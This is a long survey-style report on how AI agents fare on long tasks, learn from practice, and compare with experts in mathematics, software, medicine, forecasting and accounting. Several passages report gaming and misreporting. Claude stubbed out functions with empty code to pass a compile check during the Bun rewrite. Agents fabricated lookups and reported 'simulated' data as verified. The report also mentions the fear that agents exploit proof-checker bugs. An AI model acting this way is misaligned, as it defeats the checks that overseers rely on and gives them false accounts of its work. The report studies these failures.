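The error rate can also change during a task. To measure how well models carry out a plan, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when the models answered without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

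Accuracy on individual turns was falling, either because the conversation was getting longer or because the models could see their own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and tested the models on turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no more resistant to this effect.

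Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pretraining, because the most plausible continuation of a transcript full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Larger models had the same weakness, so it looks like a structural limit of that kind of training.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training with rewards may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, it may have helped that the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn began afresh. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

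When models had to add a list of words in a single turn without reasoning, no model tested could handle more than six words at 80% accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Nearly all leading models now reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this simple form probably does not cause most of their failures on long projects.

But the score counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number, even if the total it started from was wrong. Reasoning stopped old mistakes from causing new ones, though the experiment does not show that it repaired the old ones. If an earlier mistake went uncorrected, a client who asked for the total would still receive a wrong answer.

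Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that error rates rose during long tasks in nine mostly small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In one task, an agent had to follow a chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. Seven of the nine models always reached a target two links away, but none reached a target 16 links away more than a third of the time. Across the other tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third.

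Mittal nevertheless reports that p^N fit the decline in success best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This is weak evidence for a constant error rate, because the alternatives were a straight line and a sudden drop, and neither allows for an error rate that rises gradually.

Mittal's results got worse when the models could see less text, which suggests that the models needed their earlier working. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, warns against confusing the number of steps in a task with the amount of text a model can read or the information a system keeps. Zhao's results with longer lists show that the amount of text can matter too. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, deleting old mistakes from view can also remove something the agent needs.

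### Success on longer jobs

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The study used two harnesses and three attempts at each task, and covered 23,392 runs. The table shows the average success rate in the simpler harness.

| Human time for the task | Success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
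| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

Success fell by about 24 percentage points overall, but it stopped falling after the third group, whereas a constant failure rate per minute would have made it keep falling. The type of work mattered more than its length. When partial credit was given, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while scores on document tasks hardly changed (0.74 to 0.71). Some document tasks take a person most of an hour but need only four to eight actions from an agent. Success on freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index also did not drop as the projects got longer.

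Khanal and colleagues argue that errors cluster, meaning that an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. They treat the half-hour to two-hour tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones. If each quarter of a longer task were as likely to succeed as one of the shortest tasks, Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, should have completed 33% of the longer ones (0.758⁴), but it completed 22%. Mistral Nemo also completed fewer of the 5- to 30-minute tasks than this kind of calculation predicts. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it had completed even the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest.

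This evidence is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on the half-hour to two-hour tasks. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 85% when the formula predicts 74%. Using a factor of four also understates how far these models exceeded the prediction, since the tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones.

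Clustering of errors would not by itself make success fall faster, either. If two steps each fail 10% of the time independently, both succeed 81% of the time, but if they always fail together, both succeed 90% of the time. A model that does worse than the formula predicts must be facing harder steps or making more errors as it goes. GLM-4.5 Air's early failures fit the explanation that the steps are harder, because an agent that never completes the first part of a task hasn't carried errors over from completed parts. Agents may well persist in their mistakes, but success rates are a poor measure of whether they do.

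Agents can be inconsistent even on short jobs. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test, τ-bench, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single try, but only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so some tasks must have been much easier than others. A job that combines many such tasks seems likely to contain a few mistakes, so the result depends on whether the agent finds them.

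### Where failed runs go wrong

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude, and lengthened the tasks by inserting steps or joining several tasks together. As the tasks grew, planning errors and memory lapses, such as forgetting an earlier constraint, came to dominate the failures. An automated judge classified the failures, and its labels closely matched people's in a check of 40 runs.

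Unlike a wrong sum, a forgotten constraint can affect every later step. Khanal and colleagues' second harness gave agents a notepad, a seemingly obvious remedy for forgetting, but it never improved results on the longer tasks and made them worse for six of the ten models, apparently because writing and rereading notes used up steps and space.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of failed runs. It begins with an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up. It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

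They then examined 95 other failed runs by six multi-agent systems and recorded the earliest fault in each run that led to the final failure. Half of these faults occurred within the first 18% of the run. The most common kind was a wrong decision made with adequate information (42%), and another 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup the agent had never performed.

In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

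Agents responded to errors in 34 runs, mostly by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the agent soon returned to the same loop. Park and Choi's website agent similarly kept every change it made because it judged each one an improvement.

Claude annotated the runs, and no person checked a sample of its records. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those cases, which gives the annotations some outside support. When the two differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, often one where a false assumption entered the plan. The runs also came from older systems, such as Magentic-One, so the percentages may not describe the agents of late 2026.

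### What failure records cannot prove

Failed runs are a biased sample for studying recovery. Suppose agents make a serious early mistake in 100 runs, repair it in 90 and fail in the other ten. The ten failures alone would show no recoveries, although the recovery rate was 90%. The method used by Wang, Wen and colleagues strengthens this effect because it selects the mistake that was still unrepaired at the end. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human annotators, the agents had repaired the mistake the annotators marked and then failed because of another one. Estimating the r in r/(q + r) therefore requires successful runs as well as failed ones, with a count of the mistakes the agents made and fixed.

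Examining successful runs would also show whether unused evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. Agents may overlook contradictory evidence in many successful runs too, for instance because the point was unimportant. And evidence that looks decisive to someone who knows how the run ended may have been one line among thousands when the agent read it.

Even the cause of a failure can be misidentified. Using a text search, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that 26 of 58 runs in one group had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and for 21 of them the existing labels attributed the failure to an agent other than the coordinator. Those agents may have made mistakes too, but the record doesn't show whether they would have corrected those mistakes had the runs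 continued.

Despite these gaps, failed recovery explains the evidence better than compounding alone. If errors were permanent and compounded, success would keep falling towards zero as tasks got longer, but this did not happen in Khanal and colleagues' longest tasks. Permanent errors also cannot explain why agents do much better when something outside the model exposes their mistakes. In the failed runs METR read for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an early GPT-4 had, but still struggled where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information themselves. This fits a recovery rate that depends on checks against something outside the model, so added length does the most harm in work that gives the agent few signs of being wrong.

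Failed recovery does not explain every failure. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and it may have been unable to do some of them, however many mistakes it caught. Researchers could test this better by correcting the first fault in a failed run and letting the agent continue from that point many times. In other copies of the run, they would leave the fault in place and show the agent the evidence of it. If the agent then succeeded, it had originally failed because it did not notice the fault. If it failed even with the fault corrected, the task was probably beyond it. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agents to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but they did not rerun any of them.

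## Tests of whether models learn from practice

An agent that recovers from a mistake in one task may make the same mistake in the next. Professionals improve partly by remembering what went wrong, and some researchers think this ability is the main thing models lack. Researchers test this by giving a model the same kind of task many times and checking whether its later attempts are better. These tests can show whether a model improves with experience and which kinds of memory help. They are weaker evidence about professional work because most of them use games, which give quicker and clearer results than most jobs do.

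### The argument that expertise needs practice

In his widely read 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A user's corrections may get a model working well by the end of a session, but the next session starts without what the model learned. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next student, who has never played.

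In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published the same year, the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argued more broadly that models can gain only limited new ability by imitating human text, because the text doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made. They want agents to learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from a rater's opinion of its advice. Training with checkable rewards already does something similar, but it normally ends before a model's release and covers only problems that the developer chose.

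Published text may also be a poor record of how experts work. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Experts also often don't write down reasons they could explain. A finished floor plan doesn't show the layouts the architect rejected, so a model trained on finished plans may learn what they look like without learning how to improve a bad one. The record is more complete in open-source programming, where programmers publish failed attempts and reviewers' objections, than in architecture, where most discarded sketches stay in the office.

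The main reply is that a model can learn without changing its parameters. It can keep earlier work in its context window, write notes for later sessions, or save a program to use again. Developers can also train it further on records of what happened, but that can damage what it already knows, as it did in Davidson and colleagues' experiment with invented facts. Patel doubted that written summaries would capture enough, except in text-based work such as programming.

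Researchers have mostly tested whether models learn from notes and records they keep while their parameters stay fixed. A direct test of the argument from tacit knowledge would compare two models trained on equal amounts of text, one only on finished work and the other also on drafts and the reasons for rejecting them.

### Repeated games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test based on *Earthborne Rangers*, a game in which players explore a wilderness and overcome obstacles. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it relies more on cards than on spatial reasoning.

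Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story and takes an experienced person two to four hours. There are 21 objectives, such as completing a mission, that players have to discover. In the first version of the test, models played 10 or 30 times in a row, with access to the rulebook, a card database and a map. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the models could experiment before then.

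Whenever the text in a model's context window reached 250,000 tokens, software replaced older text with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, this happens several times per playthrough, so models need to write down specific details to keep them.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced player achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

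Much of the models' trouble was tactical. In this game, damage is fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got 7.7 rounds, not many more than the 5.3 rounds of random play. These figures fit a 24-card deck that also loses one card per round in normal play, since 24/(1 + 2.1) is about 7.7. The models could therefore have made their days nearly twice as long by dealing with threats before pursuing objectives, but they did not learn to do so.

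The models also experimented too little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow a score twice as high as the weakest. There are 32 broad types of deck, but every model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also stopped exploring too early.

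Epoch AI then gave the models a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The models achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, still far short of 20. This fits the argument that experts know more than they can write down, but the models may also have been bad at following advice. A later guide that recommended a specific deck and gave step-by-step instructions helped more. Evidently, some of what the first guide lacked could be put into words, just as Forum AI was able to write down experts' standards for its automated judge.

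### Measuring improvement in models and people

A rising score doesn't prove that a player has learned, because experimenting may have lowered the player's early scores. Later in July, Epoch AI began comparing a long run with a separate short run. The long run gives a model eight practice playthroughs and then two that count. The short run has only the two that count, with instructions to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the model's better result from the last two playthroughs of the long run minus its better result from the short run. At first, learning scores were negative or too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

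A person can't forget the game and start again, so for people Epoch AI compared the last two playthroughs with the first two. It used personal and professional contacts to recruit 15 people, two of whom dropped out, and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They played the same game through a text interface. Their first playthroughs did not count, which may have lowered their early scores and made them appear to learn more than they did. However, Epoch AI reviewed the records and found that they had made an earnest effort from the start.

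Models then improved quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* author page, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one card that made fatigue and travel much easier to manage. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full potential, and the best human player had exploited it too. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure general skill at the game. That is reasonable for a test of broad learning, though many employers would value an employee who found such a shortcut.

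By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained between two and three. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 is not among them, so its gain may have depended on the version of the test.

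The models' parameters did not change while they played, so fixed parameters do not prevent a model from improving with practice, at least over ten games. It is less clear how long the improvement would continue. Earlier models gained little more from 18 playthroughs than from ten, and Epoch AI stopped running the longer test before Fable 5.2 came out. People may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

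The test may also understate what models can learn. Generality Labs, which audited the first version for Epoch AI, found that models left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. It suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers good note-taking part of the ability it wants to measure. That is a fair way to test a model as users receive it, but a harness that made models keep better notes might raise scores without any change to the model.

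### What a model carries forward

A second test shows how much the form of memory can matter. In ARC-AGI-3, players must work out the rules and goal of each unfamiliar game without instructions as they go through its levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to write. Its best score rose to 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted the conversation when it grew long.

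The difference was even larger at low reasoning effort, where Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the one that kept its reasoning. Its notes were precise and dense, and recorded positions, rules and planned moves in a shorthand it had invented, but they evidently left out something useful. On games it solved with both harnesses, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens when it kept its reasoning, perhaps because it did not have to work out the same things again.

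ARC Prize compared these results with those of about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. On 96% of levels, Astra with its reasoning preserved used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and it used 51.7% fewer on average. It therefore needed less experience of a new game than a typical successful player. But the games have fixed rules and goals, and each is a separate puzzle, so the result doesn't show whether a model gets better at a job over several months.

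Models can also store what they learn as software. In a different harness, which let it run its own code, Astra played a maze game with guards. It began with a program for finding a route, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. A saved program can preserve a method exactly, including steps that a note might leave out. Saving programs works best when the lesson is a rule that a program can follow.

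According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, repeated compaction in the Codex harness could lose details such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI has added a memory feature to the harness that lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes omit. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

OpenAI's announcement does not compare work done with and without these notes. It reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving information from texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Being able to find an old test result should help an agent avoid repeating a failed fix, but the agent also has to identify the result as relevant.

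Keeping more text in context does not always improve a model's score. When Epoch AI delayed compaction until the context window was about 90% full, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points higher on EBR-bench, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points lower, a difference of about three objectives for each model. A longer record may contain a useful detail but can also make it harder to notice.

Another method turns experience into short general lessons. Google Research's *ReasoningBank* gives the example of an agent that gets stuck loading more and more results on a web page. The agent saves a lesson to check which page it is on before loading more, which could also help on other websites. Such a lesson is closer to what a professional learns from a mistake than a list of past clicks is, and it addresses the auditors' complaint about notes full of anecdotes.

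Saved lessons can become less useful when an agent's tools change. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests this with 802 tasks, adding tools, written skills or specialist agents in stages. Experience saved from earlier stages did not consistently help. Even without saved experience, agents sometimes failed at tasks they had previously solved because the harness offered more options. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7%. An agent can therefore seem to forget a skill even though its parameters have not changed.

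### Whether practice carries over to new tasks

Experts can use what they learn from one job in the next, even when the jobs differ. Researchers from Amazon, TU Dresden and Universität Hannover tested something similar by having models improve the harness for an agent that played ARC-AGI-3 games. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* reports that the changes helped on the games used for development. On games held back for testing, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a margin of error that ran from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35. The changes may have helped a little on these games, but they may also have had no effect or made performance slightly worse.

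Practice seems to help more when models can repeatedly test the same piece of work. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it ran against the strongest opponents. This doesn't prove that practice caused the higher scores, because better models may run more practice games. Setting the number of practice games for each model would separate the two explanations.

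Even GPT-6 Astra's programs won only 7% of their games against three of the best programs written by people. The one-hour limit was part of the reason, since human programmers can keep improving a program for much longer. A fairer test of learning would give the models more time and check whether their programs kept improving after the first few hours.

Models also improve at games from one release to the next. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A client may not care whether a model improved through its own practice or was replaced by a better release, but the new release usually won't include what the old model learned about that client's preferences unless someone kept notes on them.

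### From a game to a profession

*Earthborne Rangers* is in some ways easier to learn than a profession, because the rules stay the same, every playthrough ends with a result, and a bad game does no harm. A jeweller may not learn that a setting was too weak until the stone falls out a year later, and then has to work out whether the design, the metal or the wearer was to blame. A model that can't improve with the game's clear feedback would probably struggle with feedback this slow and ambiguous, but success at the game is weaker evidence that a model could learn the jeweller's trade.

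The game is harder in other ways. Epoch AI chose it partly because models were unlikely to know it, whereas they have already read a great deal about accounting or law. A model might do good work in those fields with little practice, or need to learn only one employer's preferences. A single game can also have peculiarities that affect the result, such as a card that removes half the challenge. Doubao (2026) offers a broader test of how agents learn from their surroundings. Only eight of its 134 tasks are games, and the others include scientific work, software and optimisation problems.

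None of the game scores measures taste. Claude Fable 5.1 made its crowded graph for Epoch AI without a designer's comments on a first version. To test whether practice would help, an employer could give an agent a series of real jobs over several months, with comments on each one. A second copy would do the same jobs but lose its notes after each one. If reviewers increasingly preferred the first copy's work without knowing which copy had done it, its notes would be the likely reason.

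## Fields where models match or beat experts

Some professional work has clear results, as games do. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, a program passes or fails its tests, and a predicted event happens or doesn't. If a lack of grounded verification causes the quality gap, models should match experts in fields like these and fall short elsewhere.

Comparing fields tests this idea only roughly, because fields differ in much more than how their work can be checked, and successes get more publicity than failures. The exceptions are therefore more informative than the general pattern. Fiction is one, because training models on authors' books closed the gap in short passages without any checker. A field where models have a good check and still fail would be the opposite kind of exception.

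The timing of the check also matters. A model can use a proof checker while it works, but only the graders can use a test's answer key. The model may still have benefited indirectly if its developer trained it against similar keys.

| Field | Outside check | Could the model use it while working? | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A program checks every step | Yes | Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis | November 2026 |
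| Rewriting a program | The program's existing tests | Yes | Finished in 11 days, with 19 known new faults | May 2026 |
| Medical diagnosis | The published diagnosis | No | 83%, against 36% for general physicians | October 2026 |
| Forecasting | What happened later | No | Statistical tie with professionals | Summer 2026 |
| Month-end accounting | A rubric for a table of figures | No | 100%, against about 37% for junior accountants | October 2026 |
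| Tax work | A rubric by tax experts | No | Best agent passed 10.8% of attempts | October 2026 |
| Inventing a training method | Measured performance of the trained model | Yes | 15% and 2% of a human method's gain | October 2026 |
| Computer work in 55 sub-industries | Hidden reference results | No | Best agent passed 45.9% of tasks | Autumn 2026 |

The link between models' success and their ability to check their work is weaker than expected. Models beat people at diagnosis and accounting without being able to check their answers, but did badly at inventing training methods even though they could measure every attempt.

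### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the strictest check of these fields. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of definitions and theorems.

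In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from an axiom, a definition or a result it has already accepted. For example, it can check that 2 + 2 = 4. Lean builds the whole numbers by counting up from 0, and it defines addition with two rules: a + 0 is a, and adding the number after b to a gives the number after a + b. The kernel applies the second rule twice and the first rule once to show that 2 + 2 is the number two places after 2, which is 4. A proof about prime numbers needs far more steps, but the kernel checks each one in the same mechanical way.

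Lean's kernel does not check whether a theorem's statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a mistake that made the statement too weak could make a famous theorem trivial to prove.

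The Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes proves less than the paper claims. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 results does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code. Three retractions are too few to show that Lean checking prevents them, but a proof checker would have caught that kind of error.

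Volunteers dealt with each of these risks when they checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Rubinstein separately compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

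Using several proof checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people feared an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen an agent try this without being asked to. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

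People also contributed to the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that Alpöge is a number theorist who held a fellowship at Harvard and now works at Anthropic. He guided the approach until, as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also draws on Mathlib and on other mathematicians' published results. It is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together with a strict checker than of what a model can do alone.

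The checker ensured that the proof was correct, but not that it was readable. Alpöge released the code and a four-page note, but no paper. Rubinstein's draft guide reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove, so readers still need the code for the hardest part. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November and also passed his checks. Lean accepted both this version and the original, which was more than 200 times as long.

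One result shows what experts can add to a model's proof. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take time proportional to n² for n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They had made a similar assumption about the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

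According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. The new exponent would save only about 1% of the running time on a list of a million numbers. The result matters because researchers had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution.

### A program with a million checks

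*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to move Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Many of Bun's bugs came from memory-management mistakes that Rust can catch before a program runs. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to rewrite it. With Claude, he finished in 11 days, and the model's work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

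The old program defined what the new one should do. Its tests make more than a million checks and are written in a third language, TypeScript, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the Rust version. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. They translated the files, fixed about 16,000 Rust compiler errors, and then worked through the failing tests. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong without seeing the writer's reasoning.

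Passing a check was sometimes easier than doing the work. When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the work to reject suspicious workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours. Later tests would probably have caught the empty functions anyway, which is an advantage of using several different checks.

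The finished program passed every test but still had 19 known regressions, features that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the old program added a file to a list inside a safety check. Rust removes that kind of check from the released program, so the released version stopped adding the file. Sumner's team has fixed all 19, but a million checks evidently didn't cover everything.

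Sumner maintains Bun and decided to merge the new code, so it met the standard of acceptance by someone who has to use the work. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a model that was unreleased at the time. There is some outside evidence that the new version is in use. The programmer Willison (2026) found a version number that Bun had not yet released in his own copy of Claude Code, which fits Sumner's account.

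The project needed little original design. Sumner says the Rust code feels familiar to his team because it closely follows the Zig code, which means much of its readability came from the people who wrote the original. An agent writing a new program doesn't have an existing design to copy or a million tests.

### Diagnoses and forecasts

Doctors and forecasters usually learn whether they were right only after they have committed to an answer. Models have done well in both fields anyway, which suggests they don't always need a check while they work.

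Microsoft tested its diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, in a simulation that released information step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports on the study, which appeared in *Science* in October. Several agents acted as a panel of doctors that questioned the patient, ordered tests and debated the diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

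The physicians were generalists working alone, while hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. Reference materials helped them a lot. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), they were right on only 22% of the hard cases without textbooks or web searches. Colleagues might have raised their score further. Much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel added a further gain, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

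The test also measured only part of a doctor's work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. A real patient may describe symptoms vaguely, refuse a test or need treatment before anyone is sure of the diagnosis. Microsoft plans a hospital study that could measure some of this.

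Forecasts can be judged against later events. The website Metaculus asks people and AI systems for the probabilities of future events and scores their answers logarithmically, which discourages them from overstating their confidence, whereas many tests of models reward a confident guess. In the basic version of the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of q scores ln q if it happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect a score of −0.61 by reporting 70%, but −0.93 by reporting 95%.

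In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier.

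A bot can't learn the outcome of an election before forecasting it, but its developer can test it on thousands of past questions. The bot may therefore have already benefited from outside checks during development. A forecast is also a simpler product than a report on the same election, because a probability has no layout, tone or length for a client to care about.

### Two tests of accounting and tax work

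Two tests from October 2026 give very different impressions of how well models handle financial work. Mercor and Surge AI, which ran the tests, have a commercial interest in the results because both sell expert-made data to AI developers. A low score suggests that developers need more of this data, while a high score suggests that the data works.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a Mercor test in which twelve licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, worked through four simplified cases of closing a company's books at the end of a month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and produce a table of results. Their average score was about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

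The accountants' low score reflects the test's design more than their competence. Mercor originally built the tasks to defeat models. They contained easily overlooked details that affected many later figures, so one missed number could ruin a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. Barton acknowledges that the test favoured models' strengths, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out talking to clients.

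Surge AI's tax benchmark tests more of what Mercor left out. Its 50 assignments include 1,789 files, and the client may not know what to ask. In one assignment, the client believes his company operates only in Alabama, but its crews' work log lists jobs in five states, so the company may owe taxes in the others.

The woman selling her condo also didn't know what to ask. GPT-6 Astra missed the deadline for her tax exclusion in all five attempts, while Claude Opus found it in all five. Results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, and they show that a current model can find the deadline. But in another case, Opus 5.5 assumed without support that a separating couple were not legally married, and told them so.

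Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the benchmark, but only 10.8% of its attempts passed. Surge AI counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets at least 95% of the rubric. The announcement gives no scores for human tax advisers, who might also do badly by that standard, so comparing the 10.8% with Mercor's 100% doesn't show how far models are from experts.

The completeness of the instructions explains the different results better than access to a check does, because only the graders had the rubric in both tests. Mercor's accountants and models knew what table to produce, while Surge AI's agents had to work out which problems mattered. Financial work can still be hard for models, even though it involves numbers. On MBABench 2.0, which asks agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, the best pass rate Snorkel AI lists is 15.8%.

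### Measurable tasks that models fail

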